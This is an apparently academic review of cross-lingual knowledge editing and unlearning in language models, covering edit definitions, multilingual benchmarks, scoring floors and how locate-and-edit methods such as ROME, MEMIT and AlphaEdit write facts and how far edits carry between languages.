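# Cross-lingual failures of knowledge editing and what they show about removing facts from language models

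## Knowledge editing, deletion and multilingual models

Knowledge editing is a group of techniques for changing what a trained language model answers about a chosen fact while leaving its other answers alone. A model's knowledge is held in its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, rather than in a table of facts that an engineer could correct. The weights don't change after training ends, so some of the model's answers go out of date. *Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the Honkai series, whose fourth game, *Honkai: Star Rail*, came out on 26 April 2023. A model whose training ended before that date would probably answer that the series has three games. Retraining a whole model to correct one fact is very expensive, so researchers look for smaller changes that would correct it.

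Unlearning, a field related to knowledge editing, aims to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model and does not require a new answer in its place. The demand comes from privacy law, copyright disputes and worry about dangerous information. If an engineer changes a fact in English and a multilingual model still gives the old answer in Chinese, the edit was incomplete. Whether this implies that a deletion made the same way would also be incomplete depends a good deal on what counts as a fact, an edit and a deletion.

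### One fact, many sentences

Researchers in this area write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Canada, capital, Ottawa) in *Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025). To test a model, they turn the subject and relation into text ("What is the capital of Canada? The answer is:") and check whether the model continues with the object. Because the triple is not tied to a language, it can be turned into a prompt in any language, usually with several wordings in each. Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024), in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, compiled about 35,000 facts in 13 languages, with three wordings of each relation per language. In English, (Bach, BirthCity, Leipzig) becomes "Bach was born in the city of" and two other sentences.

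A multilingual model has one set of weights for all its languages. How it gets from a Chinese question to a Chinese answer is only partly understood, and the best descriptions come from small models. Wang, Adel and colleagues used the logit lens to examine LLaMA2-7B, a 2023 model. This technique converts the model's internal state at each layer into the word it would produce if processing stopped there. The early and middle layers determine the relation. From about layer 12, the correct object starts to rise in the ranking of candidate words, often in English whatever the language of the question. From about layer 28, the English word drops in the ranking and its equivalent in the language of the question replaces it. This last step can fail, as in one Chinese example where the middle layers arrive at "Ottawa" but the model outputs the Chinese word for Toronto.

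In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) traced a similar route through Llama-3.2-3B, though they call it a hypothesis. The model answered only 21.3 per cent of their multilingual questions correctly. In roughly a fifth of the errors, the right answer appeared in English partway through the model but was lost in the conversion to the other language. In the rest, it never ranked first in either language. A model can therefore be right in English and wrong in Chinese before any edit, so when an edit seems not to have carried over to another language, the fault may predate it.

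### What counts as an edit

Wang and colleagues gave the definition in their 2023 work that most of the later literature follows in one form or another. Let $M$ be the model before the edit and $M'$ the model after it, $q$ the question to edit and $a$ the new answer. The *edit scope* $S$ is the set of all inputs that mean the same as $q$. The edited model must then satisfy

$$M'(x) = a \ \text{ for every } x \in S, \qquad M'(x) = M(x) \ \text{ for every } x \notin S$$

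After a successful edit, the model gives the new answer to questions within the edit's scope and otherwise behaves as it did before. Researchers separately score reliability (the edited question itself), generality (its paraphrases), locality (unrelated questions) and portability (questions that require reasoning from the new fact).

For two languages the definition needs one more ingredient, a translation function. Call the language of the edit the *source language* and the language of the later question the *target language*, and let $T$ translate a text from the first into the second, so that $T(S)$ is the translated scope. The condition above still holds for source-language inputs, and a second one joins it for target-language inputs $z$:

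$$M'(z) = T(a) \ \text{ for every } z \in T(S), \qquad M'(z) = M(z) \ \text{ for every } z \notin T(S)$$

The right-hand half of the definition separately requires that an English edit leave unrelated Chinese answers unchanged. The definition puts conditions only on the model's answers, not on its weights.

*Propagation* is the effect of a source-language change on answers in a target language. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, also require that the edit be computed without the target-language version of the fact. Otherwise an engineer could edit the fact twice, once in each language, and call the result propagation.

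*CLM-Bench* (Hu, Zhou and Xiao, 2026) contains 1,010 paired Chinese and English edits, developed from Chinese first and drafted with help from the language model DeepSeek-R1. The example used from here on is the sample record in the instructions given to DeepSeek-R1. In English, the prompt is "The main economic form in medieval Europe was", the true answer is "manorial economy" and the new answer is "industrial manufacturing". In Chinese, the prompt is 中世纪欧洲的主要经济形式是, the true answer is 庄园经济 and the new answer is 工业制造. The new answer is deliberately false. A model is very unlikely to have learned it in training, so if the model gives that answer after the edit, the edit is the cause.

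When the edit is made in English, its scope includes the paraphrase in the same record, "The main mode of production in medieval Europe was", but not, say, the economy of medieval China. If the model is then asked in Chinese, it may give the old answer, 庄园经济, which means the edit has not propagated, or the new one, 工业制造, which means it has. It may also give something else, such as the Chinese for "farming", a broken string of characters, or the words "industrial manufacturing" in English, which a strict comparison with the Chinese target would mark as wrong. This last kind of result is hard to classify. The English edit may have disturbed the Chinese answer without transferring the new fact, and a score that counts only new answers cannot distinguish that from a Chinese answer that never changed.

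There are several ways to make the edit, and Durrani, Mousi and Dalvi (2025), in *Editing Across Languages*, a survey of the multilingual work, sort them into families along these lines:

- Locate-and-edit methods, such as ROME and MEMIT, choose particular layers and compute a small weight change that writes the new fact there.
- Fine-tuning-based methods change the weights by ordinary gradient training, either on the new fact or on examples of applying edits.
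- Hypernetwork methods train a second network whose output is the weight change.
- In-context editing states the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged.
- Memory-retriever methods keep the edits in an external store and fetch the relevant one when a question arrives.

In-context editing and retrievers that leave the weights unchanged cannot delete a fact, because the fact remains in the weights. Only failed edits that change the weights could therefore be evidence about deletion.

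### Deletion, suppression and removal

The usual definition of unlearning compares the model with one that nobody has. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning for language models, write $p^*$ for the outputs of an ideal model, retrained from the start on everything except the data to forget. Unlearning then means finding, among the output distributions $\mathcal{P}$ that a given method can reach, the one closest to it:

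$$p_u = \operatorname*{arg\,min}_{p \in \mathcal{P}} D(p, p^*)$$

Here $D$ is any measure of distance between two distributions. Researchers in this field call retraining the "gold standard", a term that *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) keeps in quotation marks. Retraining is often too expensive, and it removes only data that someone can identify in the training set. An engineer could remove every copyrighted picture of Spiderman and still get a model that draws something very like him.

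Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Editing as Unlearning*, use a weaker condition. For a question $x$ in the set to forget, with old answer $y$, the changed model must satisfy $f_{\Theta'}(x) \neq y$, and it must answer every other question as before. This differs from their definition of an edit only in that the new answer to $x$ can be anything except $y$, rather than one specified answer. They then treat unlearning as a special case of editing in which the new answer is a refusal such as "I don't know".

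The two definitions can give different results for the same model. Under the lighter condition, a model edited in English to answer "industrial manufacturing" has also unlearned "manorial economy", at least in English. Under the retraining standard it has not, because a model never trained on text about manors would be more likely to answer with something about farming than with factories. The third outcome in Chinese, where the model gives neither the old answer nor the new one, fails as an edit but counts as unlearning under the lighter condition.

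Both definitions depend only on a model's outputs, and a model that has lost the information can give the same answers as one that still contains it but never outputs it. *Suppression* means that the fact no longer appears in answers but someone can still recover it, while *removal* means that the information is no longer in the weights. Ren and colleagues sort unlearning methods by which of the two their designers intended, and review findings that many methods meant for removal may in practice only suppress. Bogen and colleagues use "removal" slightly differently, to mean taking away the influence of particular training data, which may leave the fact in the model if it also learned it from other documents.

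Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, offer an exact criterion for removal. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, for instance whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Imagine a world where the answer is 1948 and another where it is 1949, train a model in each, and apply the same unlearning procedure to both. If the procedure removes the information, nobody can tell from the weights which world a model came from. Write $Y$ for the answer, $\theta$ for the trained weights and $U$ for the procedure. The condition is

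$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The restriction to unguessable facts matters. The medieval example would not qualify, because anyone who knows a little about serfs and villages could work out the manor from the rest.

Nobody can compute that quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with an attack. They applied unlearning to a set of unrelated facts, retrained the model on some of them, and tested it on the others. The retraining should not teach the model the other facts, so any it recovers must still have been in the weights. Working mainly with Llama 3 8B, they recovered at least 88 per cent of the accuracy the model had before unlearning. This held for every method they tried, when the facts came from the model's original training and its other abilities stayed largely intact. This is one 2024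 study of three methods, but it shows a practical difference between suppressing a fact and removing it.

### Asking in another language

Unlike the retraining attack, asking a question in Chinese doesn't require access to the weights, but it probes the same gap. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, call any way of getting at a piece of information an *access path*, such as a paraphrase, a translation, a different script or an adversarial prompt. Translation is convenient to study because it changes the form of the question but keeps the information roughly fixed. They distinguish behavioural forgetting, where a model appears to have forgotten under one particular test, from information inaccessibility, where no path in a stated family recovers the fact. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) had already included translation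 among its tests, using Spanish and Russian prompts on a version of Llama 2 that two other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter.

Testing an edited model in a second language gives stronger evidence of failed deletion than of successful deletion. If someone deletes an unguessable fact in English and the model still supplies it in Chinese, the information is still somewhere in the weights and the removal has failed. If the model no longer supplies it in Chinese either, the fact may still be accessible by some other path. Lizzo and Heck acknowledge that this kind of evaluation can strengthen the case that a fact has become inaccessible but cannot certify deletion.

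If a model still gives its old answer in Chinese after an English edit, the interpretation depends on how the model stores facts. The literature starts from two simple accounts, which Ifergan and colleagues place at opposite ends of a range. In the first, the model has a separate record of each fact for each language. An English edit changes only the English record, so the old Chinese answer, 庄园经济, remains, and a thorough deletion has to be repeated in every language. In the second, which Verma and colleagues describe as the "interlingua" hypothesis, the model has a single shared record of each fact and converts it into the language of the question. If this hypothesis is right, an edit or deletion made in English should also take effect in Chinese without further work.

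Ifergan and colleagues based a method on this contrast. They edit a fact to a false answer in one language and check which other languages then give the false answer. The method assumes that the edit changes the stored fact itself, but Verma and colleagues caution that the layer where an editing method writes is not necessarily the layer where the model stores the fact. The two pictures are also not the only possibilities. In *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models*, Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024) examined multilingual BERT, an older and much smaller model, and concluded that one model can hold different facts in different ways, which they sorted into three patterns labelled independent, shared and transferred.

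## How benchmarks measure whether an edit crosses languages

To measure whether an edit crosses languages, researchers need the same fact, the same questions and the same new answer in at least two languages. The easiest way to get these is to translate an existing English test set, and several benchmarks began that way.

### Translated test sets

Wang and colleagues built Bi-ZsRE from ZsRE, an English question-answering set that others had already adapted for knowledge editing. Each of the 1,037 test items contains the question to edit with its new answer, a rephrased question to test generality, an unrelated question to test locality and a question to test portability. GPT-4 translated the items into Chinese. Three native speakers then corrected about 6 per cent of them, and a fourth person checked the corrections. The 10,000 training items and 3,000 validation items, which some editing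 methods need, were only machine-translated, using the cheaper GPT-3.5.

Durrani and colleagues' survey describes two datasets with more languages. MzsRE covers 12, including Spanish and Thai, and its creators translated it with Google Translate, without human revision. Its test set has 700 items per language, with the same parts as in Bi-ZsRE, according to *Merging Methods for Multilingual Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2026). BMIKE-53 combines ZsRE, CounterFact and WikiFactDiff and covers 53 languages. Its creators translated it with GPT-4o, inspected some of the output by hand, and translated samples back into English to see how closely the wording matched the original.

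Hu and colleagues object to this whole approach. A set translated from English contains many obscure foreign people and places and few that matter in Chinese, and its sentences are often stiff. A model may then get a Chinese question wrong because it barely recognises a transliterated name, rather than because the edit failed. A translator could also render the answer "manorial economy" as 庄园经济 or 庄园制 (roughly, "the manorial system"), but a strict comparison accepts only the version in the file. Translating back into English would not catch either fault, since an unnatural sentence about an obscure person can come back word for word.

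The translated ZsRE sets also test locality weakly, because each item has only one unrelated question. *Adaptive Stepwise Reasoning for Localized Cross-Lingual In-Context Knowledge Editing*, a 2026 conference paper without peer review by Jiang, Kumadaki and colleagues, introduces a five-language set called Multi-CounterFact with ten unrelated questions per fact. All ten ask about the same relation as the edit, where a careless edit is most likely to do damage. In the medieval example, one might be "The main economic form in medieval China was". Methods can score much lower on this stricter test. Durrani and colleagues credit ReMaKE, a memory-retriever method, with excellent locality, but its locality on Multi-CounterFact averaged about 22 per cent for English edits to GPT-4o-mini. The models also differ, so the test may not account for the whole gap.

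### Test sets that start from the facts

*MLaKE* (Wei, Deng and colleagues, 2024) takes its facts from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, instead of translating them. It keeps only the single-step facts that Wikidata lists in all of English, Chinese, Japanese, French and German, so the names are the ones that speakers of each language use. ChatGPT then proposed false new answers, with instructions to keep them plausible. For example, Carl Sagan's employer could change from Cornell to another institution, but not to "Glass Cup". ChatGPT also wrote the questions, which five language experts reviewed. The set has 1,072 matching single-step questions in each language, and a further 4,072 multi-step questions that do not match across languages. Durrani and colleagues point out that it has no paraphrases or locality questions.

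CLM-Bench, the source of the medieval example, relies least on translation. Hu and colleagues generated about 1,100 records in 24 subject areas, the largest being Chinese literature, and reviewers then removed duplicates and bad entries. But the unrelated questions come from ZsRE, so the Chinese-first method applies only to the edits. A question about medieval Europe is also not specific to China, even if it was drafted in Chinese. Hu and colleagues did not compare translated and native versions of the same facts, so their results do not show how much translation distorts the scores.

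### Scoring a Chinese answer

Suppose an engineer has made the medieval edit in English and now asks the question in Chinese. The expected answer is 工业制造, "industrial manufacturing". Wang and colleagues score the reply in two ways. *Exact match* is the percentage of replies identical to the expected answer. *F1* gives partial credit for shared tokens, the pieces into which text is cut for a model, and ignores their order. If precision $P$ is the share of the reply's tokens that also occur in the expected answer, and recall $R$ is the share of the expected answer's tokens that occur in the reply, then

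$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If each Chinese character counts as one token, some possible replies score as follows.

| Reply to the Chinese question | Meaning | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 工业制造 | the new answer | 100 | 100 |
| 庄园经济 | the old answer | 0 | 0 |
| 庄园制 | the old answer in other words | 0 | 29 |
| 农业 | farming | 0 | 33 |
| industrial manufacturing | the new answer in English | 0 | 0 |

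The reply 庄园制 scores 29 because it happens to share the character 制 with the expected answer, although it gives the old fact. Farming scores 33 for sharing 业. Replies in the wrong language, like the last one, are a practical problem for in-context editing. When the stored fact and the question are in different languages, Jiang and colleagues found mixed-language output so common that they added a final translation step.

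Wei and colleagues use a looser test that checks whether the reply contains the new answer or one of its listed aliases. This lets a model answer in a full sentence, but it would also accept a sentence that denies the new answer, such as one saying that the main economic form was the manorial economy and not industrial manufacturing.

CLM-Bench and MzsRE use accuracy per token. In the definition by Lee and colleagues, with slightly simplified notation, the expected answer $a$ consists of tokens $o_1, \dots, o_n$, $p$ is the question and $t_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before position $i$:

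$$\mathrm{Acc}(p,a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\,o_i = \arg\max_{t} P(t \mid p, t_{<i})\right]$$

At each position, the evaluator checks whether the model's most probable next token is the expected one. Evaluators often supply the earlier tokens from the expected answer, regardless of what the model would have written. For example, a model unaffected by the edit would first choose 庄, the start of the old answer, and so miss 工. The evaluator then supplies 工, which makes 业 easy to predict because 工业 is the ordinary word for industry. The model may miss 制, but 造 is easy to predict after 工业制. It gets two tokens out of four, or 50 per cent, for an answer it would not have given.

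*Efficacy* is the share of cases in which the edited model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. In the example, the edit succeeds if 工业制造 is more probable than 庄园经济 as a continuation of the Chinese question, even if 农业 is more probable than both. The name is also used for other measures, which causes some confusion. Lee and colleagues call their per-token accuracy "efficacy", and Durrani and colleagues mention another benchmark whose "efficacy score" is what most researchers call reliability.

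The terms for propagation also vary. Wang and colleagues test reliability only in the language of the edit, so they report propagation from English to Chinese as Chinese *generality*, the score on a translated paraphrase. CLM-Bench reports it as Chinese *reliability*, the score on the translated question itself.

### Floors

A model can evidently get a fair score without having learned anything from the edit. The *floor* is the score a model gets on a metric when no edit has taken effect, and a propagation figure is hard to interpret without it. The results for Bi-ZsRE and CLM-Bench don't include unedited models, but they do include methods that failed. A failed edit is a reasonable substitute if the rest of the model still works.

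KN, an early locate-and-edit method, failed completely on Baichuan-7B, a 2023 model for Chinese and English. After English edits, its exact match was 0 on the edited questions and on the paraphrases in both languages, but its F1 on the Chinese paraphrases was 19.69. After Chinese edits, which also failed completely, that F1 was 19.52. Most unrelated Chinese answers stayed the same after the English edits (93.32 F1 for locality), so the model still worked, and its F1 on the Chinese paraphrases without a successful edit must be close to 19.6.

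ROME's English edits scored 24.45 on the same Chinese paraphrases, less than 5 points higher. When Wang and colleagues used ROME to make the edits in Chinese, the score was 68.74. An English edit therefore got about a tenth of the way from the floor to the result of a Chinese edit:

$$\frac{24.45 - 19.69}{68.74 - 19.52} \approx 0.10$$

Exact match gives a similar proportion, 1.45 per cent for edits made in English against 12.63 per cent for edits made in Chinese, so very little crosses from English to Chinese. Exact match is also a strict test in Chinese, since even edits made in that language rarely produce the whole expected string. Answers in the test set average 4.69 tokens in Chinese and 3.11 in English, so Chinese answers have more room both for small differences from the expected string and for accidental overlap with it.

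Failed edits can score even higher on portability. On Chinese portability questions, KN's failed English edits scored 31.74 F1 and ROME's scored 31.61, so a score above 30 on these questions does not show that an edit propagated.

Not every result disappears in this way. On Baichuan2-7B, the successor model, the same method gives a floor of 19.77, and MEMIT's English edits scored 32.11 in Chinese, a gain of about 12 points. Some failed edits can't supply a floor because they damage the model, and a damaged model can score lower than an untouched one. On Chinese-LLaMA-Plus-7B, KN scored 6.66 in Chinese, but it had also changed most of the unrelated answers, with Chinese locality at 36.75.

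CLM-Bench needs the same analysis. The table gives Hu and colleagues' results for editing Llama3-8B, Meta's 2024 model, with MEMIT and with PMET, another locate-and-edit method.

| Method | Language of the edits | English reliability | Chinese reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMET | English | 19.60% | 43.15% |
| PMET | Chinese | 19.50% | 41.83% |
| MEMIT | English | 75.47% | 44.42% |
| MEMIT, higher layers | English | 85.17% | 44.32% |
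| MEMIT | Chinese | 19.55% | 63.21% |

PMET's English edits barely took effect even in English, yet Chinese reliability was 43.15 per cent. MEMIT's English edits worked well in English, but Chinese reliability was only about one point higher, at 44.42 per cent, so that score looks like the floor rather than a sign of substantial propagation. English reliability follows the same pattern. It was about 19.5 per cent after PMET's failed edits in either language and after MEMIT's edits in Chinese.

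This reading is an inference, since Hu and colleagues give no score for an unedited Llama3-8B, but their other results support it. When they moved the MEMIT edits to higher layers, English reliability rose by almost 10 points and the Chinese score stayed where it was. The Chinese score also stayed between 40 and 44.42 per cent for batches of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 English edits. On a Chinese version of Llama 2, MEMIT's English edits were far more successful in English than PMET's but gave a lower Chinese score (39.79 against 43.06 per cent).

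The floor is most likely this high because the scoring gives partial credit for easy tokens. With a batch of one, Hu and colleagues report Chinese reliability of 40 per cent after an English edit and English reliability of 33.33 per cent after a Chinese edit. If each figure comes from a single item, as the batch size suggests, all-or-nothing scoring could only have given 0 or 100 per cent. Getting two tokens out of five and one out of three right would give exactly the reported values.

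Floors also distort the summary scores. CLM-Bench's overall Chinese score averages Chinese reliability, generality and locality. For MEMIT on Llama3-8B, it is 61.71 per cent after Chinese edits and 59.33 per cent after English edits. This small gap understates how much the language of the edit matters, because the English edits score well mainly on locality, by leaving unrelated Chinese answers unchanged. PMET's failed English edits get 58.48 per cent for the same reason.

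The benchmark's score for cross-lingual transfer is worse. Hu and colleagues describe it as a comparison of accuracy in the two languages but give no formula. The published figures match the lower of the two reliabilities divided by the higher. On Qwen2-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, edits made in Chinese with AlphaEdit, a third locate-and-edit method, had a reliability of 16.91 per cent in Chinese and 17.02 per cent in English. Although most of these edits failed in both languages, their transfer score was 99.35 per cent.

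The containment test in MLaKE seems to have a much lower floor. After Chinese edits to the 2023 model Vicuna-7B with StableKE, a fine-tuning method, 1.03 per cent of English replies contained the new answer. The floor is unlikely to be much higher than that unless the edits damaged the model's English.

### An unexplained column in Bi-ZsRE

One set of figures in Bi-ZsRE is too odd to use. After Chinese edits to Baichuan2-7B with MEMIT, reliability is 35.29 F1 and Chinese generality is 93.45. These scores would mean the model usually gave the new answer to a paraphrase of the edited question but not to the question itself. ROME's Chinese edits show the same gap on all four models.

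Wang and colleagues attribute the low reliability of Chinese edits to the models' weaker Chinese. That can't be the whole explanation, because the paraphrases are in Chinese too. After KN's failed Chinese edits to Baichuan-7B, reliability is 10.22, close to the score on English paraphrases (10.49) and well below the score on Chinese ones (19.52). This is a slight hint that something in the evaluation of the reliability column may have been in English, but the paper does not settle the matter. Until someone does, the column is not evidence that Chinese edits work less well than English ones. On Baichuan2-7B, Chinese edits score higher on Chinese paraphrases (93.45) than English edits do on English paraphrases (82.54).

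### Whether the old answer survived

Most of these scores do not measure what happened to the old answer, which is what matters for deletion. Exact match, F1, containment and per-token accuracy compare the reply only with the new answer, so a low propagation score does not mean that the old answer is still there.

A model can score low on reliability in a second language and still have lost the old facts there. After 1,000 English edits to Llama3-8B with AlphaEdit, Chinese reliability was 14.79 per cent, far below the probable floor of 43. But Chinese locality was 19.20 per cent, so the edits had changed most of the model's answers to unrelated Chinese questions. They had probably also changed many of its old answers to the edited questions.

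Efficacy takes the old answer into account, but only relative to the new one. Suppose that after the English edit the model gives the old answer, 庄园经济, a probability of 5 per cent, the new answer, 工业制造, 4 per cent, and 农业 ("farming") 40 per cent. The edit counts as a failure because the old answer is more probable than the new one, although the model would now reply "farming". If the first two figures were swapped, the edit would count as a success, even though the old answer would still be nearly as probable as the new one.

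Wei and colleagues come closest to measuring whether the old fact survives in other languages. They counted how many replies stayed identical to those of the unedited model, and found that edits in Chinese or Japanese changed replies in English, German and French only slightly, and vice versa. But an identical reply does not necessarily mean that a fact survived. Before any edit, Vicuna-7B answered only 36.94 per cent of the single-step Chinese questions correctly, so many of its unchanged replies must have been wrong from the start. The count may also miss surviving facts that the edited model states in different words. A direct measure would start with facts that the model gets right in Chinese before an English edit, and count how often it still gives the old answer afterwards.

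## Locate-and-edit methods: how they write a fact and how far it carries

Locate-and-edit methods treat part of a language model as a memory and write a new fact into it at one address. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) dates from 2022, and MEMIT, AlphaEdit and PMET are later variations on it. Much of the evidence on how far edits propagate comes from studies of these four methods.

### One ROME edit

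A transformer, the design behind current language models, passes text through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B). Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token at a time. The MLP expands its input into a longer vector, then multiplies that vector by a matrix $W$. ROME treats $W$ as the memory. The input to $W$ is the *key* $k$, which identifies a subject, and the output, $Wk$, is the *value*, which the model adds to its running representation of the text.

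To make a model continue "The main economic form in medieval Europe was" with "industrial manufacturing", an engineer needs to choose a layer to edit. ROME originally used causal mediation analysis to find one. This method adds noise to the subject until the model loses the right answer, then restores internal states one at a time to see which bring it back. Verma and colleagues instead tried nine layers spread through the network and kept the one where English edits worked best, which was layer 20 in Llama-3.1-8B.

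Next, ROME computes the key for "medieval Europe" at the last token of the subject, where the model has processed the whole name. It repeats this with different random text in front and averages the results, so that the key does not depend on one context. When Wei and colleagues used the last token of the sentence instead of the subject's last token, MEMIT's accuracy on Vicuna-7B fell from 60.73 to 4.91 per cent, and ROME's from 14.93 to 6.16 per cent.

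ROME then looks for a value that would make the model give the new answer:

$$v^* = \operatorname*{arg\,min}_{v} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_v(o \mid x_j, p)$$

Here $o$ is the new answer, $p$ the prompt and $x_j$ one of $N$ random prefixes. $P_v$ is the model's probability when $v$ replaces the layer's normal output at the subject's last token. Gradient descent adjusts $v$ until "industrial manufacturing" becomes a likely continuation, leaving the model's weights unchanged at this stage.

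What remains is to change $W$ so that it returns $v^*$ by itself. The difference between the value it should return and the one it returns now is the *residual*, $r = v^* - Wk^*$, where $k^*$ is the subject's key. Many different weight changes would add $r$ at that key, and ROME takes the one that disturbs the values of other keys least:

$$\Delta W = r\,\frac{(C^{-1}k^*)^\top}{k^{*\top} C^{-1} k^*}$$

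$C$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over ordinary text. Verma and colleagues estimated it from about 400,000 tokens of English Wikipedia. It measures how large the components of existing keys tend to be in each direction, so multiplying by its inverse shifts the change towards directions where those components are small. The formula multiplies a column of numbers by a row, so the change is a matrix of rank one. In Llama-3.1-8B, $W$ has nearly 59 million entries, but the 4,096 numbers in the column and the 14,336 in the row determine the whole change.

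A toy case with two-entry keys shows the effect. Let $C$ be diagonal with entries 4 and 1, so that keys from ordinary text lie much more along the first direction than the second, and let $k^* = (1, 1)$. The row is then $(0.2, 0.8)$. The edited key receives $0.2 + 0.8 = 1$ times the residual, as intended. A key of $(1, 0)$ receives only 0.2 times the residual, while $(0, 1)$ receives 0.8 times.

The same arithmetic applies when someone asks the question in Chinese. The subject 中世纪欧洲 produces a different key, and the edited matrix can add only a multiple of the English residual to that key's value. The multiple can be large, close to zero or negative.

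### What MEMIT, AlphaEdit and PMET change

MEMIT writes many facts in one operation. Thousands of exact conditions might contradict each other or wreck the model, so MEMIT looks for a compromise that brings the new values close to their targets while keeping the old ones close to where they were. With the subjects' keys as the columns of $K$ and their residuals as the columns of $R$, the solution is

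$$\Delta W = RK^\top (C + KK^\top)^{-1}$$

In this formula, $C$ also includes a multiplier that sets how strongly old knowledge counts. Because the update balances the new fact against old knowledge, an edit may be only partly written. For a single fact, the edited key receives $a/(1+a)$ of its residual, where $a = k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^*$, so with $a = 3$ it receives three quarters.

MEMIT also spreads each edit across several neighbouring layers. It finds the target value at the last of them and measures the difference from the model's current value there. With five layers, the change to the first makes up a fifth of the difference, the change to the second a quarter of what is left, and so on until the change to the last makes up the rest.

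AlphaEdit adds a stricter protection. It takes the directions that existing keys use most and removes them from the update altogether. If the columns of $U$ are those directions, then in Verma and colleagues' formulation

$$\Delta W_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = \Delta W_{\text{MEMIT}}\,(I - UU^\top)$$

Any key that lies within the removed directions gets the same value as before. The remaining directions are approximately the *null space* of $C$, the set of directions that ordinary text hardly uses. However, if the subject's own key lies mostly in the removed directions, the projection also weakens the edit.

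The protection has not always held. After 1,000 English AlphaEdit edits to Llama3-8B, Hu and colleagues measured English locality of 12.50 per cent, compared with 90.37 per cent after the same number of MEMIT edits.

PMET searches for the value differently, optimising the outputs of the attention block and the MLP together, then using only the optimised MLP output to update the weights. This is meant to make the edit more precise, since the MLP no longer has to absorb changes that belong to attention.

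### Between English and Chinese

In 2023, Wang and colleagues found that after MEMIT edited Baichuan2-7B in English, the model gave exactly the new answer to 83.32 per cent of the edited questions, but to only 11.09 per cent of the Chinese paraphrases. A little of that drop comes from the paraphrasing, since the model gave the new answer to 73.19 per cent of the English paraphrases. The table gives MEMIT's exact-match scores on paraphrases for all four models they tested.

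| Model | English edits, asked in English | English edits, asked in Chinese | Chinese edits, asked in Chinese | Chinese edits, asked in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-LLaMA-Plus-7B | 81.97% | 6.75% | 39.34% | 8.97% |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B | 61.43% | 3.95% | 13.31% | 2.12% |
| Baichuan-7B | 49.66% | 2.51% | 14.75% | 5.59% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 73.19% | 11.09% | 88.52% | 1.35% |

Exact match is harder to achieve in Chinese on most of these models, so a fair comparison divides each cross-lingual score by the score of an edit made in the language of the question. By this measure, English edits tested in Chinese achieve 13 to 30 per cent of the score of Chinese edits, and Chinese edits tested in English achieve 2 to 11 per cent of the score of English edits. English edits transfer better on all four models, but transfer is weak in both directions.

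Hu and colleagues' 2026 scores for MEMIT on Llama3-8B showed almost no propagation in either direction when compared with the floor. Qwen2-7B may be a partial exception. English MEMIT edits scored 80.69 per cent in English and 46.60 per cent in Chinese, but PMET damaged this model too badly for its scores to serve as a floor. When Hu and colleagues moved the MEMIT edits to higher layers, the English score hardly changed (79.53 per cent), while the Chinese score fell to 37.36 per cent. Damage to the model's Chinese can't explain the fall, because the higher-layer edits preserved unrelated Chinese answers better. Editing the lower layers therefore probably produced some real propagation, perhaps 9 points of per-token accuracy.

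The side effects of an edit don't spread in the same way as the new fact, and they can fall mostly on the language of the edit. Making 1,000 Chinese MEMIT edits to Mistral-7B, a mainly English model, badly damaged its Chinese but left most of its English intact, with locality at 12.18 per cent in Chinese and 85.56 per cent in English. Wei and colleagues saw something similar when they edited Vicuna-7B in Chinese. GPT-4's fluency rating fell from 3.84 to 2.29 for the model's Chinese, but only from 4.03 to 3.81 for its English.

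English edits to Mistral-7B changed more unrelated answers in Chinese than in English, with locality of 55.12 per cent in Chinese and 74.02 per cent in English. This makes deletion harder to judge, because a missing Chinese answer might be a sign of general damage rather than removal of the fact.

### German, Hindi, Urdu and Chinese

In 2026, Verma and colleagues tested whether edits carry over less well to languages more distant from English, in which case German should do best and the other three languages worse. They made English edits to Llama-3.1-8B using a multilingual version of CounterFact, a set of deliberately false new facts. They report efficacy and the change in the logarithm of the ratio of the new answer's probability to the old one's. A change of zero means the edit made no difference to the ratio, and 1 means it multiplied the ratio by about 2.7.

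| English edits on CounterFact | English | German | Hindi | Urdu | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit, efficacy | 96.99% | 89.61% | 58.74% | 54.08% | 57.86% |
| AlphaEdit, average shift | 7.86 | 4.63 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| ROME, efficacy | 50.78% | 72.62% | 49.61% | 46.70% | 33.59% |
| ROME, average shift | 0.24 | 0.38 | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.20 |
| MEMIT, efficacy | 5.15% | 13.02% | 7.09% | 8.65% | 0.87% |

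AlphaEdit's efficacy fell from 97 per cent in English to between 54 and 59 per cent in the three more distant languages, Hindi, Urdu and Chinese, but these figures understate how much the edit weakened. An English edit multiplied the ratio of new to old answer by about 2,600 in English and 100 in German, but by only 1.2 to 1.3 in the three distant languages.

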